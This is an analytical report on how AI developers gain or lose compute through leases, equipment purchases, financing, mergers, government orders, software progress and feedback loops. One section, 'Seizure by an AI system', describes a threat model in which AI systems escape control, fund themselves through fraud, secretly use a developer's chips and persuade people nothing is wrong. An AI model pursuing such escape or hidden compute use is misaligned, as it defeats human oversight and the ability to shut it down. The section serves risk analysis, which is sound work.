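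The figure of 3.7 assumes that nothing else changed, but xAI was also expanding Colossus 2, from about 0.25 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to almost 1.5 million by late November 2026. If xAI had kept all of Colossus 2 for itself, it would have had about 1.6 million in total after handing over Colossus 1. The next table shows how the comparison depends on how much of Colossus 2 xAI rents to Anthropic. It excludes the capacity Anthropic added elsewhere in 2026 to isolate the effect of the lease.

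| Colossus 2 compute rented to Anthropic (millions of H100-equivalents) | Anthropic | xAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.26, as in June | 1.56 | 1.34 | 1.2 |
| 0.8, if prices rose by 30% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 1.1, at June's price | 2.4 | 0.5 | 4.8 |

The last two rows assume that all the extra capacity comes from Colossus 2, although SpaceX may supply some of it from elsewhere. Google is also renting capacity from SpaceX, for $920 million a month starting in October 2026, which would leave xAI with even less.

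SpaceX is replacing some of the capacity it rents out. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that the company had 1.7 GW of computing capacity at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year. If the new capacity were all IT power and filled with GB200s, it would add 1.0 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX can add capacity this soon only because it ordered the equipment long before. A rival that gave up the same chips with no deliveries on the way would have stayed behind for a year or more.

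### Taking over orders and half-finished sites

A developer can also take over another company's place in the queue for equipment. OnePwr, a company in San Antonio, had ordered gas-fired generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed more financing to complete the purchase. In late September 2026, Anthropic took over the orders, which total 1.7 GW, for $3.4 billion. These details come from a Financial Times report summarized in Stan (2026), *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. Neither company commented, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic, 3,4 miliardi per 1,7 GW di generatori a gas* (2026), so the terms are unconfirmed.

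If Anthropic keeps a fifth of the generators as spares, the rest can supply about 1.36 GW of facility power. That is enough to run GB200s equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s, but Anthropic still needs the chips and a building to put them in.

The Legal 500's *The Juice Is Worth The (Mechanical) Squeeze* (2026) expects delivery within two years and contrasts this with a six-year wait for new large turbines. That comparison overstates the time saved, because the generators are piston engines, and a new order for those takes roughly 18 months to three years. The deal therefore probably saved a year at most. It may have saved close to that, because 1.7 GW is about a third of what piston-engine makers can supply annually, and a new order of that size would have been slow to fill.

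Anthropic does not seem to have paid much extra for the time it saved. The price, which includes engineering and construction, works out to $2,000 per kilowatt, in the middle of the usual range for such engines. OnePwr was short of money, which probably helped keep the price down. The deal took no running compute from a rival, so a comparison between developers should count it only once, as a gain for Anthropic. It affected competitors mainly by taking one set of early delivery slots off the market.

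Other companies have made similar purchases. LB.ua's *FT* (2026) reports that xAI bought $2 billion of mobile gas turbines and that Google's parent company bought the energy developer Intersect at the end of 2025.

Anthropic also leases data centers through Fluidstack, a cloud company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies five sites, with 1.43 GW of IT power in total.

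| Site | Developer | IT power | Debt for construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 started out as bitcoin miners. Mining uses a lot of electricity, so these companies already controlled sites with power connections when AI developers began looking for such sites. But the AI data centers still had to be built, and at all five sites the site developers raised the debt before construction began. Anthropic took over the sites' power and permits but still has to wait for the buildings. A timeline for such a site can therefore set the wait for a grid connection close to zero, but the construction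 time stays the same.

### How Anthropic's suppliers raised the money

Anthropic announced the $50 billion program in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. It did not have to raise the money itself, because at each of the five sites a company set up for that project borrows from investors and builds the data center. Fluidstack rents the finished building, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. The project company uses the rent to repay its investors.

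Lenders might doubt that a young company like Fluidstack will keep paying for ten years or more. Google therefore promises to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops, so lenders will accept a lower interest rate. Google benefits because the sites will run its own AI processors. At Lake Mariner, investors still asked for 7.75% interest, which suggests they saw some risk of delays or of gaps in Google's guarantee.

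A similar arrangement pays for the chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys more than 1 GW of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of the loans. The largest group of guaranteed loans pays 5.75% interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5%, and will be repaid last if the company can't repay all its loans.

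The two sets of loans total almost $50 billion. Investors provided much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so a developer with a visible breakthrough could probably borrow more. Because of the guarantees, a rival could also end up with some of the compute that Anthropic counts today in a crisis. If Fluidstack stopped paying at Lake Mariner, Google could take over the lease, and if Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold.

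### The most that a takeover could add

Renting, buying or seizing existing chips can never give a developer more than the world's whole stock. OpenAI had 1.7 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If it had somehow acquired all the rest, its compute would have grown by a factor of 9.4. At its recent growth rate of about fourfold a year, OpenAI would reach the same total in about 1.6 years:

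ln 9.4 ÷ ln 4 = 1.6

Taking over every AI chip on Earth would therefore help OpenAI's own research about as much as 19 months of ordinary growth in compute. It would affect the race far more, because rivals would have no chips left. A developer could do this only once, and afterward its compute could grow only as fast as chip makers delivered new chips.

A less extreme case is more useful for planning. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which left 9.9 million with everyone else. If OpenAI had acquired half of that 9.9 million, it would have had 6.7 million, almost four times as much as before. That increase equals about a year of growth at the recent rate. OpenAI's compute would have risen from 1.1 times Google DeepMind's to 4.2 times, even though DeepMind would have lost nothing.

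Renting those 5 million H100-equivalents at the price Anthropic paid in June would cost about $11 billion a month, or $134 billion a year. Anthropic might be able to afford that. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Together, these sums would cover about 19 months of rent if Anthropic had no other bills, but it has already committed around $900 billion to computing and infrastructure. Renting all the compute that OpenAI didn't have would cost about $380 billion a year, almost six times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

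These prices assume that owners will rent at the going rate, which they wouldn't if one buyer wanted half of what they had. Many have also promised their chips to other customers for years to come. The largest owners have their own AI models, and Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The easiest chips to get belong to companies that have more than they can use, as xAI did, or are running out of money.

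Even when an owner is willing to sell, its compute won't work for every purpose. Anthropic runs its models on processors from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. The software that divides the work among them took "years of significant investment to build", according to the company's prospectus. A developer that has always used Nvidia chips could take over a data center full of Amazon's chips and get little use from it for months.

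### Mergers

Epoch AI's September estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million (more than the May figure used above) and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged then, the new company would have had 2.93 million, 1.9 times as many as DeepMind, without anyone building new capacity. OpenAI alone had only 1.1 times as many as DeepMind, and Anthropic had fewer.

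US antitrust law makes such a merger slow and perhaps impossible. The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies have to notify the government before a large merger and wait at least 30 days, and a detailed investigation often takes about a year. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm, and gave up in February 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. The attempt lasted 17 months, at least as long as it takes to build a data center.

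Ordinary cloud contracts rarely face this kind of review before they start, so a developer in a hurry would probably rent a rival's chips first and discuss a merger later. Regulators could still challenge a lease that let one developer control most of the market, but by then the developer might have used the chips for months.

Some mergers change who owns compute without changing who uses it. When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, the deal itself gave xAI no additional chips, so an analyst who counts compute by use would have recorded no change from the deal.

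### What a government could do

The US government can use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to move a developer ahead of other customers. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. "National defense" has a broad meaning in the act. In January 2001, for example, the government used these powers to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a struggling utility in California.

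Priority orders could shorten several of the waits described earlier. Suppose the government gave a developer priority for 2 GW of turbines from GE Vernova, which makes about 20 GW a year. The developer might get them within months instead of in 2031, while every customer behind it would wait about five weeks longer. The total supply would stay the same, because the order could not make the foundries cast turbine blades faster.

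The act covers services, so the government could plausibly order a cloud company to give a defense project priority on its chips. Courts have never decided how far the act applies to cloud computing, however. The company would be paid, and it could argue in court that the order exceeded the law. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so anyone whose estimate relies on it should check that it is in force.

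Priority orders do not transfer ownership. The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, relying on his general powers as president. About eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. A president who wanted to nationalize AI developers today would probably need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

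Congress has passed such laws in wartime. The government ran the nation's railroads under a 1916 law from the end of 1917 until March 1920. The steel case also shows that a seizure can last for weeks before a court ends it. If a few weeks of extra compute could secure a decisive lead, a ruling after two months would come too late to prevent it.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes how such pooling might happen. Its leading developer, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, has about 20% of the world's AI compute. US officials consider using the Defense Production Act to give it the data centers of its trailing rivals, which would raise its share to 40%. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president does something similar, and OpenBrain's share reaches 50%. By then, China has already concentrated about half of its AI compute in a single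 national project.

Growing from 20% to 50% of the world's compute multiplies OpenBrain's compute by 2.5, which equals about eight months of growth at fourfold a year. A 50% share is arithmetically plausible, since the five leading developers together had about 38% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and would have 51% a year later if their compute grew fourfold while the world's grew threefold. The scenario's larger assumptions are that courts and companies would give way quickly and that OpenBrain's engineers could make its software run on its rivals' chips.

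Pooling compute matters most for competition within a country. If the US government gave one developer all the compute that American developers use, that developer would be far ahead of every other company, but the United States would have no more chips than before, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute would not change. The Chinese government might respond by pooling its own compute, restricting exports that American chip makers need, or attacking the data centers. Governments that host American data centers abroad could also refuse to cooperate.

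### Seizure by an AI system

An AI system might also take compute without permission. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether AI systems could escape their developers' control, earn money, and use it to run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier. METR thought the copies might eventually do as much work as thousands or even millions of people, and that authorities could struggle to shut them down once they were spread across many hidden groups of machines.

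The same analysis suggests that such systems could afford far less compute than the leading developers have. METR estimated that a 5% share of one common type of online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the price Anthropic paid xAI in June, $300 million would rent about 11,000 H100-equivalents for a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Even $1 billion a year would rent only about 2%. That would still be enough to run many copies of a model and do serious harm.

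An AI system that remained inside a developer could have access to much more. If it had secretly used 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, it would have had about 17,000 H100-equivalents without needing to earn any money. A developer that doesn't carefully track what its chips are doing might not notice such a small share, but it would almost certainly notice a large one, because customers' requests would slow down and researchers' experiments would stop.

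The people who run the data center could then cut its power. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips belong to other companies, which could disconnect them even if the developer hesitated. Musk has said that SpaceX can reclaim its compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, although Fortune (2026) notes that the official announcement mentioned no such clause. Being able to disconnect the chips helps little if nobody detects the problem, or if the AI system persuades people that nothing is wrong.

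Seizing many scattered computers would make the AI system harder to shut down, but would be a poor way to train a large model. During training, the machines repeatedly have to combine their updates to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), each exchange involves about 2 terabytes of data. A home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits a second needs about 44 hours to send that much. If the training run had 100,000 steps with an exchange after each one, the exchanges alone would take about 500 years. Inside a data center, the data travels over thousands of links in parallel, each several thousand times faster than the home connection.

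DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces how often machines exchange data by letting groups of them train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 500 years would shrink to about one. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model on up to 112 H100s across three continents. That model had 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the number in this example, and the company trained it on professional servers whose owners wanted the project to succeed.

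Memory is a harder problem for stolen machines. Storing a trillion parameters takes more than 80 high-end gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, and training takes several times as many. Each group of machines training a model that size would therefore need hundreds of cards with fast connections between them. Such machines are mostly in data centers, where whoever pays for the electricity may notice the extra use. Scattered computers are better suited to running copies of smaller models, which need to exchange little data with one another.

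## How to allow for better software and faster building

The counts so far treat an H100-equivalent as equally useful to every developer, but better software gets more out of each chip. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying a developer's compute by the efficiency of its software. Suppose A and B each have 1 million H100-equivalents, and A discovers how to train an equally good model with a fifth of the usual compute. B would need 5 million H100-equivalents to match A's next model with the old method, so A has a fivefold lead in effective compute even though neither developer has added any chips.

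Leads in hardware and software multiply:

lead in effective compute = ratio of compute × ratio of software efficiency

If B had twice as many chips as A, A would still be 2.5 times ahead. At the end of 2025, Anthropic could have made up for OpenAI's lead in chips with software about 50% more efficient.

The gain applies only to the activity that became more efficient. A better training method may not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model, so A could have a much better model than B and still be unable to run more copies of it.

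### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less training compute a model needs each year to reach the same capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Published estimates for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, have uncertainty ranges that together span 1.1× to 300×.

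Many of the central estimates are lower than Ho's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and all three fall between about 3× and 4× a year. At the other extreme, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It follows the models that reached a given level of capability with the least compute so far.

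Followers have an advantage in this kind of comparison because they can train on a stronger model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute. The MIRI figure is therefore a better guide to how much compute rivals need to reach last year's frontier than to how fast the frontier advances.

Poor data explains much of the remaining spread. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and Ho's earlier paper assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. A critic showed that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. A simple comparison of two models is harder to dispute and gives a gain of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad multiple-choice test.

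Some improvements also work better at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. They also compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

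A rival that copies such a method but has fewer chips gains less from it than the inventor did. In that experiment, 30 times as much compute made the same invention about four times as valuable. These training runs were tiny, however, and reaching the scale of frontier models required extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000.

### How long a software lead lasts

A developer keeps a software lead only until its rivals copy the improvement or find their own. If everyone's software improves at the same steady rate and rivals are always a fixed time behind, then:

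efficiency lead = yearly gain ^ (years until rivals catch up)

| Yearly gain | Rivals 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50× | 2.7 | 7.1 | 50 |

Six months is a reasonable starting point, since the best Chinese models are about that far behind American ones. DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months, and with less training compute, to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's announcement alone made o1 much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the compute spent on each answer.

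At 10× a year, a six-month lead gives a developer a little over a threefold advantage. For the fivefold advantage in the example, rivals would have to be more than eight months behind, or nearly 18 months at 3× a year. A single large breakthrough could also produce it if the developer kept the method secret.

Even a short lead benefits A after it ends. If A has five times B's effective compute for six months, it can do as much training as B could in two and a half years. When B copies the method, A still has the models it trained, and may already be using them to develop the next improvement.

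### Three feedback loops

AI systems that improve AI could raise all these rates. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, each with its own delay. The table gives their estimates, which they describe as very rough.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI developers | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
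| Chip design | research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | all labor in building and running chip factories | years to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵ |

The table gives the chance of acceleration for each loop on its own, after AI has taken over the work. With the first two loops running together, the chance rises to 75%, and with all three to 90%. These figures leave out regulation and conflict. The last column shows the factor by which effective compute could grow before the loop approached physical limits, if chip production used only energy available on Earth.

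According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a simple test for the software loop is whether doubling research effort, with the same number of chips, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. If it does, the same chips can run twice as much AI research, which doubles the quality again. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the effort yields 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both an accelerating loop and one that quickly fades.

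The delays still limit a loop that passes this test. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time to complete the loop rapidly approaches zero. If every improvement needed a new three-month training run, a developer could complete the software loop four times a year. To multiply effective compute by 100,000 in a year, it would need an 18-fold gain each time. Developers can make some improvements to a finished model in days, so the real limit is less strict.

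The dominant loop also affects who gains power. Software research runs on chips that already exist, so the developer with the most chips and the best algorithms could pull ahead without anyone's cooperation. Better chips require TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and suppliers in Japan and South Korea. More fabs also require mines, construction companies and power plants in many countries. Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to be well placed because they can expand their industry quickly. They think chip production would spread power most widely because so many companies and countries control something the leader needs.

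### Whether software can run ahead on fixed hardware

The main objection to a fast software loop is that experiments need compute. A thousand extra researchers can propose better experiments, but they have to share the same chips. As the easy ideas run out, each new discovery may also take more experiments than the last.

Economists have a standard formula for inputs that partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

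Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labor, all set to 1 today. ρ (rho) measures how well labor can replace compute. If ρ is negative, a shortage of compute limits how fast software can progress. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster than today software would improve.

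| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

A study of US manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research works the same way, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up software progress less than sixfold.

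Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. In the manufacturing data, the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated AI research could multiply labor by thousands or millions. The data also cover only the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a developer were as good as its best one. He finds a ceiling below tenfold implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

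In that range, he expects a lack of compute to make little difference at first. The table supports this for a tenfold increase in labor, where the speeds are 2.8 and 3.2. With a thousandfold increase, they are 10 and 32, which is already a large difference in a race.

Davidson's strongest argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A developer that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments of the same quality, so the supposedly fixed number of experiments grows too. Sceptics reply that progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest models, and that chips limit how many of those a developer can run. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. Over the past decade, developers could therefore run fewer of these large experiments each year, but software kept improving.

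Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply. If the biggest improvements only help at large scale, software may have kept improving because training runs kept growing, and progress could slow once the runs stopped growing. But developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed number of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this point in an appendix, and nobody has tested it at the scale of frontier models.

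AI researchers could also have trouble coordinating, a problem that extra chips would not solve. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide their work and combine the results.

Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

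### Evidence from 2026

Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors tried to measure the software loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for each model. Their calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. In the past, developers tripled their research effort each year, and software efficiency tripled too.
2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
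3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to make AI useful enough to triple research effort again. That takes an increase of about 15% per point.
4. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point.

At 9%, a gain of 7 points multiplies research effort by about 1.9. People and chips have to supply the rest, or progress would slow.

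The result depends heavily on two uncertain numbers, the growth in efficiency and the gain in productivity. If efficiency actually grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort only tripled, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high, as the authors note. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point, below both thresholds.

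The loop also seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to Epoch AI, contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. But more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors improved more steadily, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

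Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it found no sustained doubling of its pace. This fits the calculation, but it is one company's assessment of itself. Two members of Cunningham's group, writing for METR (2026), call their numbers a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

For a forecast of the next year, 3× to 10× is a sensible range for annual software progress. The forecast should also include a separate, less likely case in which progress is much faster and rivals can't copy it in time.

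### How far AI could shorten the waits

AI might also help developers build faster. How much faster depends on whether they are waiting for physical work, for their turn behind other customers, or for permission. The fastest known cases give a rough minimum for these waits, though some are delivery promises or plans, and all had favorable conditions.

| Wait | Physical work | Queueing | Permission | Fastest case |
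|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | lines and substations | studies, transformers | utility and state approvals | within a year, before the recent rush |
| Large gas turbine | casting, assembly, installation | most of the wait | air permit | little more than a year (Doosan) |
| Small generators and fuel cells | assembly, gas supply | orders from rivals | air permit, pipeline | 3 months for 50 MW (Bloom Energy) |
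| Data center | building, cooling, racks | crews and equipment | zoning | under 8 months for 239 MW of IT power (Colossus 2) |
| New fab | cleanroom, machines, raising the yield | lithography machines | building and environmental permits | 14–20 months (TSMC in Tainan) |
| Finished chips | over a thousand steps, then packaging | busy machines | export license for some buyers | 4 months |

The time needed to get permission varies the most, from six days for the gas plant at Abilene to more than a year for a large American fab. AI could save weeks by preparing better applications, such as grid models that ERCOT accepts the first time, but it could not make a governor lift a pause or a town change its vote. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A visible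 AI breakthrough might strengthen that opposition.

AI could help one developer find an unused turbine or negotiate for another buyer's place in the queue, which could widen a lead. But queues get shorter for everyone only if factories produce more.

Physical work is the hardest part to speed up. Better planning can let more crews work at once, and factories can assemble larger parts of a data center before shipping them. But concrete still needs time to harden, and a wafer still has to go through each machine in turn.

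At the pace of the fastest past projects, a developer that already had its chips could open a new data center in about eight months. Getting chips from a new fab would take at least 18 months, with 14 to build the fab and four to make the chips. Both estimates may be too optimistic, because Colossus 2 began beside an existing building and TSMC already had its land and permits in Tainan. An AI system much better than any human planner might build faster than this, but probably not fast enough to finish a new fab within a few months.

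Shorter waits for generators also speed up a large project less than one might expect. In the middle case for adding 8 GW, if the first small generators supplied power after eight months instead of 18 but generators still arrived at the same yearly rate, the project would finish only five or six months sooner. Doubling the number of generators that manufacturers make each year would save ten months. An AI system trying to add electricity supply quickly would gain more by expanding generator factories than by speeding up a single site.

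### When factories build more factories

Forethought calls the extreme version of this an industrial explosion. AI systems would first direct human workers and later control robots, which would build more factories and robots. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought estimates that after AI can do all human work, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. With much better technology, that doubling time might eventually shrink to weeks. National economies have typically taken about 30 years to double.

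An economy that grows at a constant percentage keeps the same size relative to its rivals, but an economy whose growth rate rises with its size pulls away. Forethought uses this equation:

output after t years = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × t)

Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5, and k is 0.001, so they initially grow at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years the outputs are 150 and 67, a ratio of 2.25, and after 15 years they are 600 and 100, a ratio of six. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can apply only until growth reaches some physical limit.

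Forethought thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else, because the other countries would otherwise form a larger economy if they traded freely with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its share rose as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution, it would reach about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

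Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle. Other countries could buy robots and take them apart, and American companies would want to sell AI services to the foreign factories where most goods are made. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. That would protect software better than machines, because rivals could still buy and examine the machines.

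Another objection is that factories, tools and trained workers have their own lead times. All industrial capital can double in a year only if the makers of every essential machine keep up or engineers find a way to do without that machine. On ASML's current plans, the number of EUV machines in use would take a little over three years to double, and GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output by only half between late 2026 and 2030. TSMC's trouble finding skilled workers in Arizona shows that money alone doesn't remove such delays.

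Forethought expects AI to shorten them by instructing ordinary workers and inventing new production methods. It also accepts that a country can't easily replace its foreign suppliers, and gives an example in which suddenly ending trade cuts everyone's output to a third. The first doubling could therefore be much slower than later ones, and it matters most if rivals are only months behind.

A single company would find this even harder. Forethought considers an AI developer that somehow acquires $1 trillion of physical capital while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, the developer would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought initially thought growth that fast was unlikely, but later added that AI might make it more plausible after a rapid burst of software progress. If the developer's capital doubled once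 a year, it would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world stopped growing.
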